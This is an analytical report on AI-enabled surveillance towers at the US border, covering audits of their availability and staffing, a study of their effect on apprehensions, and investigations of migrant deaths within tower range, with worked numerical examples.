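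CBP could also plant test alerts among the real ones. In the tower example, adding 40 recorded pictures of people to the 536 daily alerts would raise the share showing people from 7 to 13 per cent and add about 13 minutes of work a day. Telling agents afterwards which alerts were tests would give them feedback of the kind that helped Mackworth's participants. The tests would also show the station how many real people its agents dismiss. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Participants in the disc experiment found more targets when targets were more common, but they also raised more false alarms, so the station might send out more needless patrols.

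A second reviewer could catch some of the first one's mistakes. If each missed one person in ten and their errors were independent, together they would miss one in a hundred. But both would be looking at the same blurred picture, so they would make some of the same errors, just as drones with the same software do. Having both review every question from the 100 drones would also double the number of reviewers needed, from 2.5 to five. For a weapon, the second reviewer would only need to check proposed strikes, which should be few. In a search for a lost person, the second reviewer would have to check the dismissed alerts, which are nearly all the alerts.

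Allowing 30 seconds per question instead of 15 would also require five reviewers for 100 drones. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time pressure with hidden features, so the benefit of extra time alone is unclear. A person on foot covers only 18 metres in an extra 15 seconds, which hardly matters to a patrol. An attack drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 450 metres, so a tower that directs interceptors may be unable to give its operator the extra time.

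## Audits and operating records of border towers

Human review of alerts requires a working tower and an operator at the desk. Leaked records and audits show that border stations have often lacked one or the other. Most of this evidence concerns older towers, but the new ones depend on the same repair budgets and agents.

### Cameras out of service

An internal Border Patrol memo from early October 2024 reported that roughly 150 of 500 cameras on the southern border were broken, according to KYMA's *30% of U.S. border cameras are broken, according to a memo*, a local version of an NBC News story. The cameras belonged to the Remote Video Surveillance System, which people steer and monitor, not to the newest autonomous towers. Officials blamed outdated equipment and overdue repairs, according to The Independent. The memo attributed much of the problem to the Federal Aviation Administration,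 which services the cameras and had fallen behind.

Accounts of the outage differ. EFF's *U.S. Border Surveillance Towers Have Always Been Broken* (2024) describes the 150 as towers rather than cameras. That is less plausible, because if 150 towers were 30 per cent of the system, there would be about 500 in total, and the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairman Green Sends Request to DHS for Information* (2024) puts the total at a little over 200. In a letter to DHS, Green, Higgins and Bishop (2024) wrote that their sources had given them different statistics. Green, who chaired the committee, then subpoenaed the daily availability reports, according to the committee's *Chairman Green Subpoenas DHS Secretary Mayorkas Over Failure to Produce Documents* (2024). Those reports would settle the matter, but they do not appear to be public.

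CBP did not know when the cameras had stopped working, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Pappas. If so, the agency could not say whether a camera was working on the night someone disappeared near it.

GAO's yearly assessments provide the most useful later figures. CBP requires its towers to be available 94 per cent of the time, which allows each one about 22 days out of service a year. Officials told GAO that two types of tower fell short of this on average between October 2023 and March 2024, and they blamed a lack of money for repairs and replacement parts. A year earlier, they had warned GAO that the upkeep budget would be 23 per cent too small in fiscal 2024 and 36 per cent in fiscal 2025.

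In the GAO assessment of June 2026, officials reported that availability had improved for the remote video towers and the Integrated Fixed Towers, an older type with both radar and cameras. They credited a better supply of spare parts and the new radars, cameras and power equipment that CBP was fitting to make the towers autonomous. This explanation is plausible, but the officials gave no percentage, so the towers may still be below 94 per cent.

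Outages add to the losses described earlier between the radar and the agent's phone. In that example, 77 of every 100 walkers produced an alert that reached an agent, assuming the tower was on. If the tower is available 94 per cent of the time, the number falls to 72. At 70 per cent, which is the share of cameras that were working according to the memo, it falls to 54.

### Requirements met, towers below standard

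CBP's three main performance requirements for the towers are availability, detection and data transmission. These requirements did not change between GAO's 2024 and 2026 assessments, although the planned number of towers rose more than sixfold.

| | 2024 assessment | 2025 assessment | 2026 assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towers that had met all three requirements | Integrated Fixed Towers and remote video towers | "Legacy towers" | "Legacy towers" |
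| Tests of future towers against them | Not begun | Not begun | Not begun |
| Availability in service | Officials warned of upkeep shortfalls | Two types below 94% | Improved, no percentage |
| Expected date for an approved baseline | March 2024 | March 2025 | January 2026 |

The summary line of the 2025 assessment lists all three requirements as met, but the assessment also reports that two types of tower had missed the availability threshold. The most likely explanation is that "met" means the towers once passed a test and does not reflect their performance since.

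The first row also leaves open whether the autonomous towers met the requirements. GAO's 2024 assessment counted 244 of them among the 490 towers it listed by type, but named only the two older types as having met the requirements. The assessments from the next two years refer to "legacy towers", which could include the autonomous ones, since CBP counts them among the systems it merged in 2022. But GAO does not mention any new test, so about half the towers on the 2024 list may never have been through the tests that the older ones passed.

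CBP officials said they planned acceptance tests rather than a full operational test because the programme will buy no capabilities beyond those of existing towers. That was reasonable when the plan was to put more of the same towers on the same land, but it is harder to defend for the long-range towers planned for the coasts, where false alarms have different causes.

In August 2024 DHS barred CBP from buying more than 175 additional towers until the programme had an approved baseline. In December 2025 CBP ordered more than 200 from Anduril. Officials had told GAO that they expected approval by January 2026, but GAO's 2026 entry on the towers records no approval and does not explain how the order fits the condition. DHS may have lifted the condition after Congress provided new money. Officials have proposed dropping the affordability analysis and defining the baseline by the total number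 of towers and a completion date. CBP could then report the programme as on track if it put up enough towers on time.

A tower's usefulness also depends on where it stands. The programme's manager told GAO in the 2024 assessment that ease of access and willing landowners were key factors in choosing sites. These keep costs down and make repairs easier, but the site with the best view may have no road or an owner who refuses. An availability figure would not show this problem, because a tower can work all year with its view blocked by a ridge.

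### Empty desks

The best recent evidence on staffing comes from the border with Canada, where specialists monitor the cameras and sensors. GAO's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit published in February, found that the Border Patrol had filled 77 per cent of these posts at the end of fiscal 2024, down from 84 per cent six years earlier, according to Government Executive (2026). CBP put up more surveillance equipment over the same period. Officials attributed the vacancies to low pay, slow background checks, high living costs, a small pool of local applicants and few chances of promotion, according to FedScoop.

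Staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, allowing for leave and training. If only 77 per cent of those posts are filled, the desk is empty for some 39 hours a week unless somebody works overtime or an agent comes in from patrol. GAO concluded that the Border Patrol lacked the resources to monitor its land-based equipment fully, and recommended a plan for filling the posts.

The pressure on northern border stations may have eased since. Apprehensions there reached almost 25,000 in fiscal 2024, 277 per cent more than in 2019, but fell in fiscal 2025 and were still low in April 2026, according to GAO. The northern vacancies do not show how many posts are unfilled in Arizona or Texas, but the reasons officials gave for them are common to many remote places, so other stations may well have the same trouble.

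CBP presents autonomous towers as its solution to the broken cameras. Straight Arrow News' *1/3 of surveillance cameras not working at US-Mexico border* reports that a spokesperson replied to the story about the cameras by saying that the agency had installed around 300 newer towers and that artificial intelligence reduced the need for agents in "non-interdiction functions". This should help with the unstaffed desks, since a station can leave the screens unattended for part of the night if a tower alerts an agent's phone.

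A tower does not supply agents to investigate its alerts. On the northern border, the number of agents fell by about 6 per cent between fiscal 2019 and 2024, even though the number of authorised posts rose. In the earlier example, a tower at the middle threshold produces 36 correct alerts and 500 false ones a day. If an operator rejects 95 per cent of the false alerts and passes on the rest, along with all the correct ones, patrols receive 61 calls a day. If each call takes a patrol 90 minutes, the station needs about four patrols on duty at all times for that one tower.

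A second tower like it would double the calls. If the station still had only four patrols, it would have to leave half the calls unanswered, so the second tower would add many alerts but few arrests. Software that ranks alerts by threat can choose which ones to answer, but it could pass over someone in distress. A person walking slowly and alone looks less threatening than a group with large packs, but may need a patrol more.

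### What happened to arrests

*Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures* (Treyger, Robbins and colleagues, 2020) is the main statistical study of the towers. DHS paid for this RAND study, and Washington Technology cited it for the claim that people detour around towers. The researchers counted apprehensions but did not observe anyone's route. Their direct evidence of detours is an interview with a senior CBP official and a newspaper's account of a smuggler's lookout who turned a group back by phone.

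The researchers divided the southern border into the Border Patrol's own zones, about 700 of them, and used arrest coordinates to count monthly apprehensions in each. They treated a zone as covered if at least 30 per cent of it lay within a tower's detection radius. This radius, which they had to estimate for the fixed towers, doesn't account for terrain that blocks a tower's view. Between August 2015 and December 2018, Integrated Fixed Towers came to cover 27 zones, mostly in the Tucson sector in Arizona. The data end in March 2019, before CBP had any autonomous towers beyond test models.

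Their first method, *difference in differences*, compares changes over time. Suppose monthly arrests rise from 30 to 45 in a zone that gets a tower and from 50 to 60 in one that does not. The first zone gained 15 and the second 10, so the tower's estimated effect is five extra arrests a month. This estimate is valid only if both zones would have gained the same number without the tower. But migration does not change uniformly along the border, and CBP is likely to put towers where it expects trouble.

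The results depend heavily on how the researchers handled that problem. In the simplest model, fixed towers reduced apprehensions in their zones by 49 per cent. When the researchers let each sector of the border follow its own yearly trend, the reduction was 27 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 34). When they compared zones only within the Tucson sector, it was about 20 per cent.

As a second method, they compared each group of zones that got towers at the same time with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other zones whose arrests had followed a similar path beforehand. Arrests in the first group were 36 per cent lower than in its control after about two years, and arrests in the last group were 59 per cent lower within six months. The difference was not statistically significant in the three groups between. It is therefore fairly well established that arrests fell where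 these towers were installed, but the size of the fall remains uncertain.

Fewer arrests could be good or bad news. In the invented figures below, 100 people a month cross a zone before it has a tower, and agents catch 60 of them. Arrests fall by about 27 per cent in each later row.

| What happens after the tower goes up | Crossings in the zone | Share caught | Arrests in the zone |
|---|---|---|---|
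| Before the tower | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| *Deterrence*: 27 people give up | 73 | 60% | 44 |
| *Displacement*: 27 people cross somewhere else | 73 | 60% | 44 |
| *Failure*: the tower misses people agents used to find | 100 | 44% | 44 |
| Agents catch more, and many more people stay away | 55 | 80% | 44 |

Treyger and colleagues favour deterrence, meaning that people avoid the area a tower watches. This includes both people who give up and people who walk around the area. The difference matters because those who take the longer route may die on it. A practitioner writing in HSToday similarly argued that arrests often rise after new equipment arrives and then fall because smugglers have moved.

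One of the study's results fits this reading poorly. In the model with sector trends, apprehensions of Central Americans fell by 56 per cent, while those of Mexicans fell by only about 8 per cent, a drop that could have been due to chance. Many Central Americans in those years were seeking asylum and gave themselves up to agents, so they had less reason to avoid a camera. The researchers suggest that smugglers, who do not want to be caught, may have chosen the route. This is possible, but the study has no data on smugglers' decisions.

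The researchers also consider whether the Border Patrol moved agents out of the zones once towers were monitoring them. They think the agency is unlikely to move agents away from places with a lot of detected traffic. But that depends on the tower detecting the traffic. If it missed most of the people crossing, the zone would look quiet, and a sensible commander might send the agents elsewhere. Arrests would then fall further, and the tower would appear to have deterred people who had actually crossed undetected.

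Displacement can also distort the comparison. Suppose people avoid a tower and eight arrests a month move to the next zone, which serves as the comparison. Monthly arrests fall from 60 to 52 in the tower's zone and rise from 60 to 68 in the comparison zone. The estimated fall is then 16, twice the real fall in the tower's zone, although total arrests have not changed. This distortion should have been largest within the Tucson sector, where the comparison zones were close by. The estimate there was slightly smaller than the border-wide one, which suggests that the distortion was modest or that people went further than the next zone.

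### CBP's case

The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that agents and outside experts thought the Integrated Fixed Towers effective enough to extend to other remote areas with flat or rolling ground. CBP had certified the towers in 2016 after tests in Nogales, Arizona, and said they made agents safer and better informed. An agent who knows that a group has five people is better off than one following footprints in the dark, but arrest totals would not measure that benefit.

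The better numerical evidence in the RAND study comes from the other equipment. In areas where CBP put up tethered surveillance balloons, total apprehensions were about 27 to 32 per cent higher than the models predicted without them, and for relocatable towers from the same programme the increase was 27 to 35 per cent. This probably means that agents were finding people they would otherwise have missed. Treyger and colleagues rate the evidence as moderate for the balloons, because their second method gave less consistent results, and as weaker for the towers, where the findings were inconsistent or inconclusive.

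They also found evidence of a rise around the newer remote video towers, but rated it as weak. The fixed towers may differ because they are taller and easier to see, or because people in the Arizona desert have more room to walk around them. Autonomous towers could resemble either group. Anduril's standard mast is only 33 feet tall, so people may not notice it, but smugglers can learn where it stands.

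Border-wide apprehension totals are much weaker support. Agents apprehended about 54,000 people in September 2024, the lowest monthly figure of the Biden presidency, just before the memo reported that nearly a third of the older cameras were broken. That timing doesn't show that broken cameras reduce crossings, and a fall in apprehensions after CBP installs new towers is no better evidence that the towers caused it.

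### How DHS measures border security

A 2016 law requires DHS to report 43 measures of border security every year. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that the report for 2023, which reached Congress in January 2025, covered 40 of them. Of those, 19 differed from the law's definitions in what they covered or how DHS calculated them. DHS also had no systematic process for checking whether the data were reliable, and it had carried out only two of GAO's eight earlier recommendations.

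The most important measure for towers is the number of people who cross without being caught. DHS estimates unlawful entries with a statistical model that it has not properly reassessed since 2016. Such estimates rely on a *repeated trials* model, according to Treyger and colleagues. The simplest version assumes that people whom agents catch and send back will try again. If agents return 1,000 people, all of them try again and 500 are caught a second time, the chance of being caught is 50 per cent. If only 700 try again and 500 are caught, the chance is 71 per cent.

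The answer therefore depends on how many people try again, and their reasons for doing so have changed a lot since 2016. When survey data were unavailable for the 2023 report, DHS used historical data instead. GAO objected that this did not test whether the model still made good predictions. DHS plans to keep using the model until an alternative produces valid estimates.

DHS has calculated a simpler measure, the *interdiction rate*, which is the share of known crossers whom agents catch. This rate can fall even when a tower works well. Suppose that 40 groups cross in a day, and agents learn of 20 and catch 15, a rate of 75 per cent. If a new tower then detects 36 groups but the patrols are busy and catch only 18, the rate drops to 50 per cent, even though agents have caught three more groups. If the tower breaks, the groups it would have detected drop out of the calculation and the rate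 rises again.

The Border Patrol also asks agents to record which equipment helped with each arrest. In 2017 GAO found that agents had credited some arrests to the wrong technology and that the Border Patrol had not given them enough guidance. Reason (2024) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the agency could not yet fully quantify what its surveillance technology contributed. Even accurate records would cover only arrests, and would not count people who walked past a tower without being caught.

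### Errors that nobody counts

GAO examines whether CBP follows its own requirements and spends money properly, so its reports cover tower numbers, spending, delays and staffing. They give the 94 per cent threshold for availability but no rate at which towers detect people on foot. A tower that was switched on all year could have a perfect availability record even if it missed half the people who passed it.

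Wrong classifications are just as hard to find in these reports, although they would be easier to count. Agents who respond to an alert usually learn whether a smuggler, a rancher or a cow triggered it. If CBP recorded that result for every alert, an auditor could calculate each tower's precision and how often armed agents went out to meet someone who was there lawfully. The auditor would also need to check a sample of the alerts that operators dismissed.

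The Border Patrol could use footprints to identify people its towers missed. Agents already smooth dirt roads by dragging tyres along them, then return to look for fresh prints. Prints that cross a road inside a tower's viewshed, with no matching alert, would indicate a miss. This method needs no new equipment and would include people who were trying to hide, but wind erases prints and some people cover their shoes. It would not work on rock or for the coastal towers.

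## Studies of deaths near border towers

Researchers and journalists have used the locations where bodies were found to examine the claims that towers push people onto deadlier routes and that towers fail to bring help to people within their view. These locations are among the few facts about a crossing that do not depend on the tower's own software. The two claims need separate evidence, because if everyone avoided the towers, nobody would die in view of one. Both can still be true, since few people crossing on foot know where every tower stands, and a detour around one may lead past another.

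### What a detour costs

In 2019 Chambers, Boyce, Launius and Dinsmore tested the claim about routes in one busy corridor of southern Arizona. They modelled the energy a person would spend walking across the land, and compared the results with changes in surveillance equipment and with where searchers had found remains. They reported a significant correlation between the locations of the equipment, the routes people took and the locations of the remains. Coda Story describes the study as peer-reviewed and notes that there is little other research on border surveillance and migrant deaths.

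An invented example shows what such a model calculates. Suppose a valley route is 20 km long, and a mountain route around the towers is 28 km long with 1,000 metres of climbing. A walker with a pack who burns about 60 kilocalories per kilometre on the flat would burn 1,200 on the valley route. On the mountain route, the same walker would burn 1,680 for the distance and roughly 750 more for the climb, about twice as much in total. The body turns most of that energy into heat and sheds the heat by sweating, so the walker would also lose more water on the mountain route.

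The 2025 study in *Political Geography*, cited by Washington Technology, found that avoiding surveillance zones doubled water loss. Researchers have to estimate such losses because they can hardly weigh people who are crossing in secret. A doubling matters because water is heavy, which limits how much people can carry. For example, someone carrying 8 litres would have 2 litres to spare on a valley route that takes 6, but would run 4 litres short on a mountain route that takes 12. For a person who weighs 70 kg, that shortfall is almost 6 per cent of body weight, enough in great heat to leave them weak and confused, possibly with hours still to walk. Doubled water loss does not mean that twice as many people die, because survival also depends on other circumstances, such as whether someone finds a cattle tank or twists an ankle.

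The evidence on routes is weaker than some summaries suggest. The Conversation states that research on the location of remains "does demonstrate" that towers pushed people onto more lethal routes beyond the zones of detection. According to Undark (2021), Chambers's analysis found that people moved to hotter and more rugged ground after the government had both added agents and installed sensors and radar towers. If these changes happened together, a map of remains cannot show whether people were avoiding the agents or the equipment.

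The places where remains are found also don't reliably show the routes migrants took. In KNAU's *Fewer migrants are crossing the Mexico-Arizona border* (2026), Miranda Haley of Humane Borders, a group that keeps water tanks in the Arizona desert, points out that recorded deaths cluster along roads because that is where people reach the bodies. If searchers rarely visit the mountains, a map of recorded deaths understates any shift of migrants into them. Volunteers can cause the opposite error, overstating a shift into an area, by searching hardest where they expect to find someone.

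### Heat, patrols, walls and smugglers

Radar towers cannot have caused the first rise in border deaths, which began before the towers existed. In 1994 the government adopted a policy called Prevention Through Deterrence, which pushed people away from the usual crossing points in cities such as San Diego and El Paso and into the desert. Deaths in the Arizona desert grew tenfold between 1998 and 2003, according to *Border deaths persist even as fewer cross*. DHS conceived SBInet, its first network of radar towers, in 2005. Towers may since have kept the number of deaths high or moved the deaths elsewhere.

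The effect of towers is hardest to separate from the effect of patrols. Joel Smith, who manages operations for Humane Borders, told KNAU that in 2006 people simply walked through the Altar Valley, a long valley south-west of Tucson. He said they now cross the steep Baboquivari mountains because the Border Patrol "has flooded the Altar Valley". His account supports the claim that enforcement moves people to harder ground, though he was describing agents. He also said the mountains have less surveillance, so agents and surveillance may both have contributed.

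The New Republic's *The Ghoulish, Bipartisan Tradition of Death at the Southern Border* lists fixed towers, walls, checkpoints and helicopters among the obstacles that force people onto longer walks. Smugglers choose their clients' routes around these obstacles. Chilton Tippin, quoted by the University of Colorado Boulder (2025), says that lookouts near El Paso sit on the peaks, watch for agents and guide groups through. A smuggler may choose a mountain because agents dislike climbing it, whether or not there is a tower in the valley.

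The effect of heat is easier to separate from that of towers, because a hot summer can raise the number of deaths along a whole corridor but does not explain why deaths would move from a valley with towers to a mountain without them. A detour around towers explains little when people die close to help. A researcher interviewed in Tribuno del Pueblo described people dying inside city limits in New Mexico, one of them near the shoulder of a busy road, and blamed recent asylum policies for part of the increase in deaths.

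Campaigners often cite a more dramatic figure, the rise in deaths per arrest in the Border Patrol's Tucson sector. KJZZ's *U.S.-Mexico border deaths continued even as Border Patrol arrests plummeted* (2026) reports data from No More Deaths, an Arizona advocacy group. In 2024 there were 157 deaths and more than 463,000 arrests, or about 0.34 deaths per 1,000 arrests. In 2026 there were 117 deaths and just over 18,000 arrests, or 6.5 per 1,000, 19 times the 2024 rate.

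Most of that increase could come from who is counted in the arrests and when remains are found. Many people arrested in 2024 were seeking asylum and gave themselves up. If they made up nine-tenths of the total, the rate among the rest was about 3.4 deaths per 1,000 arrests. According to KNAU, most remains also lie for several months to a year before anyone finds them. If 50 of the 117 people had died in earlier, busier years, the rate for 2026 would fall to 3.7. The 2024 figure needs less correction for this delay because the years before it were also busy. Both shares are invented to illustrate that a 19-fold rise in the ratio is compatible with almost no change in the danger to someone trying to avoid capture.

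Factors unrelated to towers also contribute to deaths. Humane Borders told KJZZ that it had to remove 12 water stations along the Arizona border, and a volunteer for No More Deaths said deaths had increased in one affected area, Organ Pipe Cactus National Monument.

It is fairly well established that enforcement as a whole moves people onto more difficult terrain, but it is unknown how much of that shift the towers cause. A better test would compare deaths in corridors that received towers but no extra agents with deaths in similar corridors that received neither. It would use estimated dates of death rather than the dates when searchers found the remains.

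### Counting deaths within range

The main evidence on whether towers bring help comes from *Dying on Camera*, a September 2026 investigation by the magazine MIT Technology Review and the news site Times of San Diego. The reporters spent 15 months on it and interviewed more than 45 people, including Border Patrol agents and medical examiners.

*MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes how reporters assembled records of deaths since 2015. More than 1,700 cases came from Humane Borders, which covers Arizona, and nearly 1,000 from No More Deaths, mainly for California and New Mexico. Texas does not publish such records, so the reporters requested them from the sheriffs of 17 counties. Fourteen supplied usable files, which added more than 1,500 cases. After removing deaths without a precise enough location, the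 reporters had nearly 4,000.

The tower locations came from a database that EFF published in April 2026, which lists about 600 of the roughly 800 deployed towers. The reporters used satellite images to check the position of each tower they included, and older images to see when it first appeared. Greg Hess, the medical examiner of Pima County in Arizona, advised them on estimating a rough date of death from descriptions of a body and its surroundings. They could then leave out people who had probably died before the tower went up.

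MIT Technology Review found more than 1,050 migrant deaths within the advertised range of a border tower, about a quarter of the cases it analysed. Nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. More than 110 of the deaths, all since 2021, were near Anduril's autonomous towers, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). Other deaths were near towers made by Elbit and General Dynamics.

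The totals depend on the radius the reporters drew around each tower. Privacy International's *Anduril surveillance towers line up along US-Mexico border* gives an Anduril tower's range for detecting a person as 2.8 km, while DHS lists 1.5 miles, or 2.4 km. A circle with the longer radius covers about 36 per cent more ground, so a count of deaths inside it would probably be higher. The 200 missing towers lower the count, because it leaves out every death that was within range of only those towers.

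### Which deaths a camera could see

Terrain can hide a person who is within range of a tower, so the reporters also estimated each tower's viewshed, the area visible from it. Viewshed software uses a map of ground heights and draws a straight line from the camera to the spot where someone died. If the ground rises above that line at any point, the view is blocked.

A viewshed map depends on the assumed height of the person, since a low bank can hide someone lying down but not someone standing. It also omits features too small for the height map, such as bushes and narrow gullies, where people look for shade.

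*Torres de vigilancia con IA en la frontera de EE.UU* (2026), the Argentine news site VirasoroVirtual's account of the investigation, reports that some towers could see as little as 10 per cent of the area they supposedly covered. Yet most of the deaths were in areas the towers could see. This is stronger evidence against the towers than the total of 1,050 deaths, although "most" could mean about 530 deaths or nearly all of them.

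In a separate count for California, the Times of San Diego found at least 138 cases in four years in which searchers recovered remains within range of a tower. MIT Technology Review then estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of the places, or at least 70, according to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026). The California count overlaps with the national one in area and period, so adding the two could count some cases twice. It centres on the Otay Mountain Wilderness outside San Diego, where ridges make a tower's advertised range especially misleading.

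Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman, was one of the people who died there. Perlmutter (2026) recounts in *She died at the San Diego border* that she crossed the border in the early afternoon of 14 September 2025 and was lost after a couple of hours. She sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked. In the last one, that afternoon, she said she could not go on. About two weeks passed before anyone collected her remains.

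A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away with a view of the place. A newer Anduril tower was 1.4 miles away, just within the 1.5-mile range that DHS lists, but on the other side of a hill. A count by range alone would include both towers, although only the older one could have detected her. The Border Patrol did not answer the reporters' question about whether the older tower was working.

### José Morales Bernal

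José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024, within range of three Anduril towers that CBP had recently installed. According to *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026), his crossing should have set off a chain of alerts and human responses.

Workers at a nearby landfill saw him that morning. Hours later they found him lying motionless on the sand and called the Border Patrol. He was dead by the time agents arrived 45 minutes later. The autopsy listed the cause of death as environmental exposure.

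Newsroom America reports that he was 360 feet (110 metres) from the nearest tower, while VirasoroVirtual reports 360 metres. Feet are more likely, because the investigation first appeared in an American magazine and a translator can easily change the unit without converting the number. The difference matters little for judging the tower. In the image from the example camera used in earlier sections, a standing man would be about 240 pixels tall at 110 metres and about 73 at 360 metres, compared with 11 at the standard tower's full listed range.

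Morales was therefore not too far away for the software to recognise. A radar aimed at distant ground might miss someone close to the mast, but he was also within range of two other towers. A dune or a building may have hidden him from all three. The radar may have lost him when he stopped moving, or the software may have labelled him as something else. A tower may also have raised an alert that nobody responded to. The call from the landfill shows that agents could reach him in 45 minutes once they knew about him, so an alert that morning might well have saved him.

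Eighteen other people died in the same stretch of desert that year, all within range of the same three towers. VirasoroVirtual describes two more cases near Anduril towers. In one, two brothers had walked more than a kilometre within range of two towers when the younger, aged 30, began struggling to breathe. His brother dragged him into the shade and later waved down a helicopter, which finally brought agents, but the younger man had already died.

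In the other case, a 24-year-old woman died at a spot that, according to the terrain analysis, should have been within a tower's view. Her body lay there for weeks until agents on patrol found it. The failure to detect her body is weak evidence of a fault in the tower, because a body does not move and soon cools to the temperature of the ground, leaving little for radar or a thermal camera to detect. A failure to detect her in the hours before her death, when she was presumably still walking, would be stronger evidence.

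### What agents reported

Agents and former officials described failures of both the software and the response. The software sometimes classified groups of people as cattle, according to Newsroom America. At long range, people walking close together can merge into one wide, low shape, which may explain the error. It is worse than a false alarm because the tower does not alert an agent when it labels people as animals, so nobody looks at the picture.

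Uno TV's *EE. UU. gasta miles de millones en vigilancia fronteriza* reports that towers failed to raise alerts for rafts on the river that were covered with tarpaulins. Several agents also estimated that in the early years the towers failed to record 10 to 15 per cent of the events they should have detected. This is the closest thing to a public miss rate for the towers, but it relies on the agents' memory and is probably too low.

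Agents can know that a tower missed someone only if they find other evidence of the person, such as footprints or a signal from a buried sensor. Suppose 200 groups cross and agents find traces of 100 of them. If the tower recorded 87 of those, the agents would put its miss rate at 13 per cent. The other 100 groups may have walked on rock or hidden among trees, where the tower also does worse. If the tower recorded only 60 of these groups, its miss rate for all 200 was 26.5 per cent. On the other hand, the software may have improved since those early years, as Anduril says.

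In other cases, someone knew about the danger but help came too late. Uno TV reports that a camera operator watched migrants fall into a river, and that volunteers passed on the coordinates of lost people whom searchers later found dead. Agents told the reporters they were too few to answer every alert, which is consistent with the vacancies GAO found on the northern border.

Agents can also delay deliberately. Context's *Surveillance tech makes U.S.-Mexico border even deadlier* describes agents in Arizona who knew which path some migrants were likely to take and planned to intercept them when they came down from a mountain. Waiting makes sense for an arrest, because it spares the agents a climb and the migrants have few other ways out. But a person with heatstroke may die before reaching the bottom. Agents receive an alert labelled "person", and they can't tell from that label whether someone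 is dying or can wait until evening.

### The replies from CBP and Anduril

CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, Hilton Beckham, replied that the towers use artificial intelligence to detect and classify people, vehicles and animals and to alert agents. She said the agency evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes. According to the reporters, she did not substantively answer their detailed questions. DHS headquarters refused them a border visit that local officials in Big Bend, Texas, had approved.

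Anduril said that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. It added that a tower's actual range depends on terrain, obstacles and the privacy limits CBP sets for each tower. All of this is correct, and the privacy limits are a real weakness in the investigation because outsiders cannot see where they are. Anduril also suggested that some of the investigation's data were inaccurate but did not specify which. General Dynamics referred the reporters to CBP, and Elbit did not reply.

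Officials have promoted aid to migrants in distress as one of the network's benefits, according to Marketplace's *Flaws in AI-powered surveillance tech are costing lives at the southern border* (2026). There appears to be no public count of rescues that began with a tower's alert. Without one, the 110 deaths near Anduril's towers can't be compared with the number of people the towers helped to save, and a hundred rescues would justify a very different opinion of the towers than ten thousand would. A useful count would include only people who needed medical help or water, since an agent could describe almost any arrest in the desert as a rescue.

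CBP also has few reliable figures on deaths. DHS does not track deaths near towers, according to Newsroom America's *Illinois Democrat to Introduce Bill Ending Southern Border Surveillance Tower Program* (2026). Officials who oversaw border security in the last four administrations told reporters they believed such deaths were rare or never happened, but none could cite a government analysis. Sources said CBP had never audited deaths near its towers, although it has been able to since at least 2015.

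Such an audit would have to start from an incomplete list of deaths. CBP's Missing Migrant Program records deaths and remains, but Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports that GAO found many cases never entered the programme's records. The programme has published no data since 2023. No More Deaths compiled its own list from medical examiners, sheriffs and other authorities. Its *US-Mexico Border Death Map and Database* (2025) reports 20 to 40 per cent more deaths than CBP's official count, depending on the sector. The group campaigns against CBP's policies, but its figures come from public records that others can check.

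### What a death within range cannot prove

The investigation's dates for both the towers and the deaths are approximate. Satellite images can show that a tower appeared between January and May, for example, but not on which day. A date of death can be much less certain. In one April, the Pima County medical examiner received reports of eight migrant deaths, according to *Deaths persist in Arizona desert, despite fewer migrant crossings*. Two of the people had died less than a day before someone found them and one less than a week before, but the other five were skeletons. A skeleton found in June beside a tower built that spring could belong to someone who died before the tower was there.

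A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison with similar ground that has no tower. About 26 per cent of the deaths happened within range of a tower, but whether that is high depends on how much of the walking happened there. The table shows the risk of death within range, relative to the risk elsewhere, for three hypothetical shares of the walking.

| Share of all walking that takes place within range | Risk of death within range, compared with elsewhere |
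|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 times as high |
| 26% | the same |
| 50% | about a third as high |

CBP puts towers where it expects people to cross, so the share may be large, and the 1,050 deaths could then be consistent with towers that save many lives. CBP also prefers sites that are easy to reach, which affects the count because searchers tend to find remains near roads. They may recover a higher proportion of the people who died near towers than of those who died in roadless mountains.

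Researchers also cannot calculate a tower's miss rate from the number of deaths alone. If 200,000 people walked past Anduril's towers and the towers detected 95 per cent of them, 10,000 people would still have passed unnoticed, far more than the 110 who died. The count does not support the claim by Delia Ramirez, a member of Congress, that the towers simply do not work. Ramirez cited the investigation when she announced a bill to end the tower programme. The deaths do show that people within range of a tower, often with nothing blocking its view, cannot rely on getting help, and CBP has offered no figures on how often help comes.

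### Telling a miss from an unanswered alert

For most of the deaths, the reporters could not determine whether a tower missed the person or an agent failed to respond. The Border Patrol does not disclose which alerts it received around the time of a death. It keeps footage only if an internal investigation begins, according to Newsroom America.

EFF's *California Coastal Community Must Reject CBP's AI-Powered Surveillance Tower* quotes a CBP analysis that mentions a possible 30-day limit on keeping images. Under such a limit, if remains lay undiscovered for six months, any images of the death would be deleted months before the remains were found. But agents reached Morales on the day he died, and searchers recovered Gómez Hernández after about two weeks, so CBP could have saved any images that existed in both cases if it had opened an investigation in time.

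An investigator would need records from the hours before a death showing whether the tower was working, which areas CBP had set it to ignore, every track the software opened, every alert and what the operator did about it, and where the patrols were. Comparing these records in order would let the investigator distinguish failures that look identical from outside.

| What the records show | Likely failure |
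|---|---|
| The tower was off, or a hill or a privacy limit blocked its view | The software had no chance to detect the person |
| The tower was working with a clear view, but opened no track | The radar or camera missed the person |
| The software opened a track but labelled it "animal", or scored it below the threshold | Wrong classification |
| The tower raised an alert, and the operator dismissed it or never opened it | Human review |
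| The operator confirmed a person, but no patrol set out | Unanswered alert |
| A patrol set out but arrived too late or searched the wrong place | Slow or misdirected response |

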